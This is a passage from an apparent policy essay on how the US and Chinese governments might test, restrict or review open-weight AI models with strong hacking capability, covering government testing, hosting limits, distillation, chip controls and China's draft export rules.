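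The US government can test these models without anyone's permission once the weights are public. The NSA can run its classified benchmark on its own machines and retrain the model as much as it likes. CAISI published its GLM-5.3 report 20 days after the weights were released. By then, attackers had the model too, but hospitals and software makers can still learn from a quick assessment what they may soon face.

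Testers can sometimes start earlier. Moonshot offered Kimi K3.1 Pro through its own service for 12 days before publishing the weights, and UK AISI and CAISI had used a similar period in July to test Kimi K3. Testers can't retrain the model during this period, and the NSA could hardly send classified tasks to a Chinese company's servers. Still, when a developer won't cooperate, this may be the closest the government can get to a pre-release check. It could prepare unclassified tests in advance and run them on the first day of access.

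Limits on use, such as the hosting conditions and Entity List measures that officials had considered since 2025, would do less to prevent hacking, for the reason Amodei gave against a ban. They could still keep a risky model out of a bank, which is useful when the model tends to ignore instructions.

The government could also pressure the platforms that host models. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* can be downloaded from Hugging Face, an American company. If Hugging Face removed it, the model would be harder for casual users to get. But people who already had the weights could upload them elsewhere, and American defenders would lose an easy source of a tool that attackers still had. An advisory discouraging particular uses would be milder and would leave defenders free to decide whether to use the model.

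Action against distillation takes effect earlier, since it might slow development of the next Chinese model. American developers can look for suspicious accounts and close them, and the government can threaten sanctions. The effect would depend on how much of the Chinese developers' progress comes from copying. Moonshot attributes K3.1 Pro's improvement to reinforcement learning with far more computing power. It has disclosed too little about its data for outsiders to rule out distillation, but if its explanation is broadly right, closing accounts would not have prevented most of the gain.

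Chip restrictions might then matter more. Constantin reports that in July the White House accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips. Chip controls are a blunt way to limit hacking ability because they affect everything a company trains, including harmless products. They also take a long time to work and do nothing about weights that are already public.

An agreement between the American and Chinese governments would be the most direct solution. They share an interest in one because a criminal can use an open model to attack a Chinese hospital as easily as an American one.

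### What China's draft rules would cover

By October, China's commerce ministry had proposed export controls of its own. They would ban exports of AI technology that generates or alters malware and restrict AI tools for finding software flaws, AsiaOne reports. The draft mentions the danger to critical infrastructure, the defence industry and core government systems. It was still open for public comment in late October.

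The draft has broad exemptions, so it may not cover a model like GLM-5.3, even though it sounds as if it would. According to another AsiaOne report, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (October 2026), the draft exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers. Other open-source exports would get simplified licensing. The draft also leaves out access through websites, apps and programming interfaces.

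The models already on Hugging Face therefore seem unaffected by the new rules. It is less clear whether the rules would cover a new model, because its weights are not public until release. If the ministry treated publication as an export, the developer might need a licence, if only a simplified one, and Chinese officials would then have a say before release that American officials lack. The ministry could also interpret the open-source exemption broadly and let new releases through. It said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

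Moonshot announced its cuts about a week after the draft appeared, but it must have decided on them earlier, because a developer can't remove data from several stages of training and produce a finished model in a week. Perhaps it expected rules of this kind, or was responding to the heavy criticism of Zhipu's launch in August.

### The American developers

In practice, the extension could bind only developers that the United States can pressure. The best known are OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Thinking Machines, all of which have released open-weight models. It could also affect Reflection AI, whose head appeared with Cairncross in August.

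No American open model seems to have been near the trigger that autumn. In September, CAISI ranked GLM-5.3 as the best open-weight model at hacking, and it also ranked first among open-weight models on Barry's index. GLM-5.3 scored well below Sol on ExploitBench, so the American open models available then were presumably even further from the trigger. The retraining tests that OpenAI ran on gpt-oss and Thinking Machines ran on Inkling also suggest this.

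OpenAI and Google both have closed models far stronger than any they have opened, so either could cross the trigger whenever it chose to open one. They already deal with the government over their closed models and would find another review easy enough. The extension would be a greater burden for Thinking Machines and Reflection AI, which are smaller, and for Meta or Nvidia if they decided to compete with the best Chinese models.

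Such a company would probably reach GPT-5.6 level after a Chinese developer did, and by then delaying its release would protect very little. Officials could then shorten the review, but they would need to have tested the Chinese models promptly to know that the American one added nothing new.

An American company could also reach the trigger by retraining Chinese weights. GLM-5.3's MIT licence allows this, and Kimi K3.1 Pro shows how much extra training can improve an existing model. The first American open model above GPT-5.6 level might therefore come from a small security startup that didn't know the White House expected to see the model before release.
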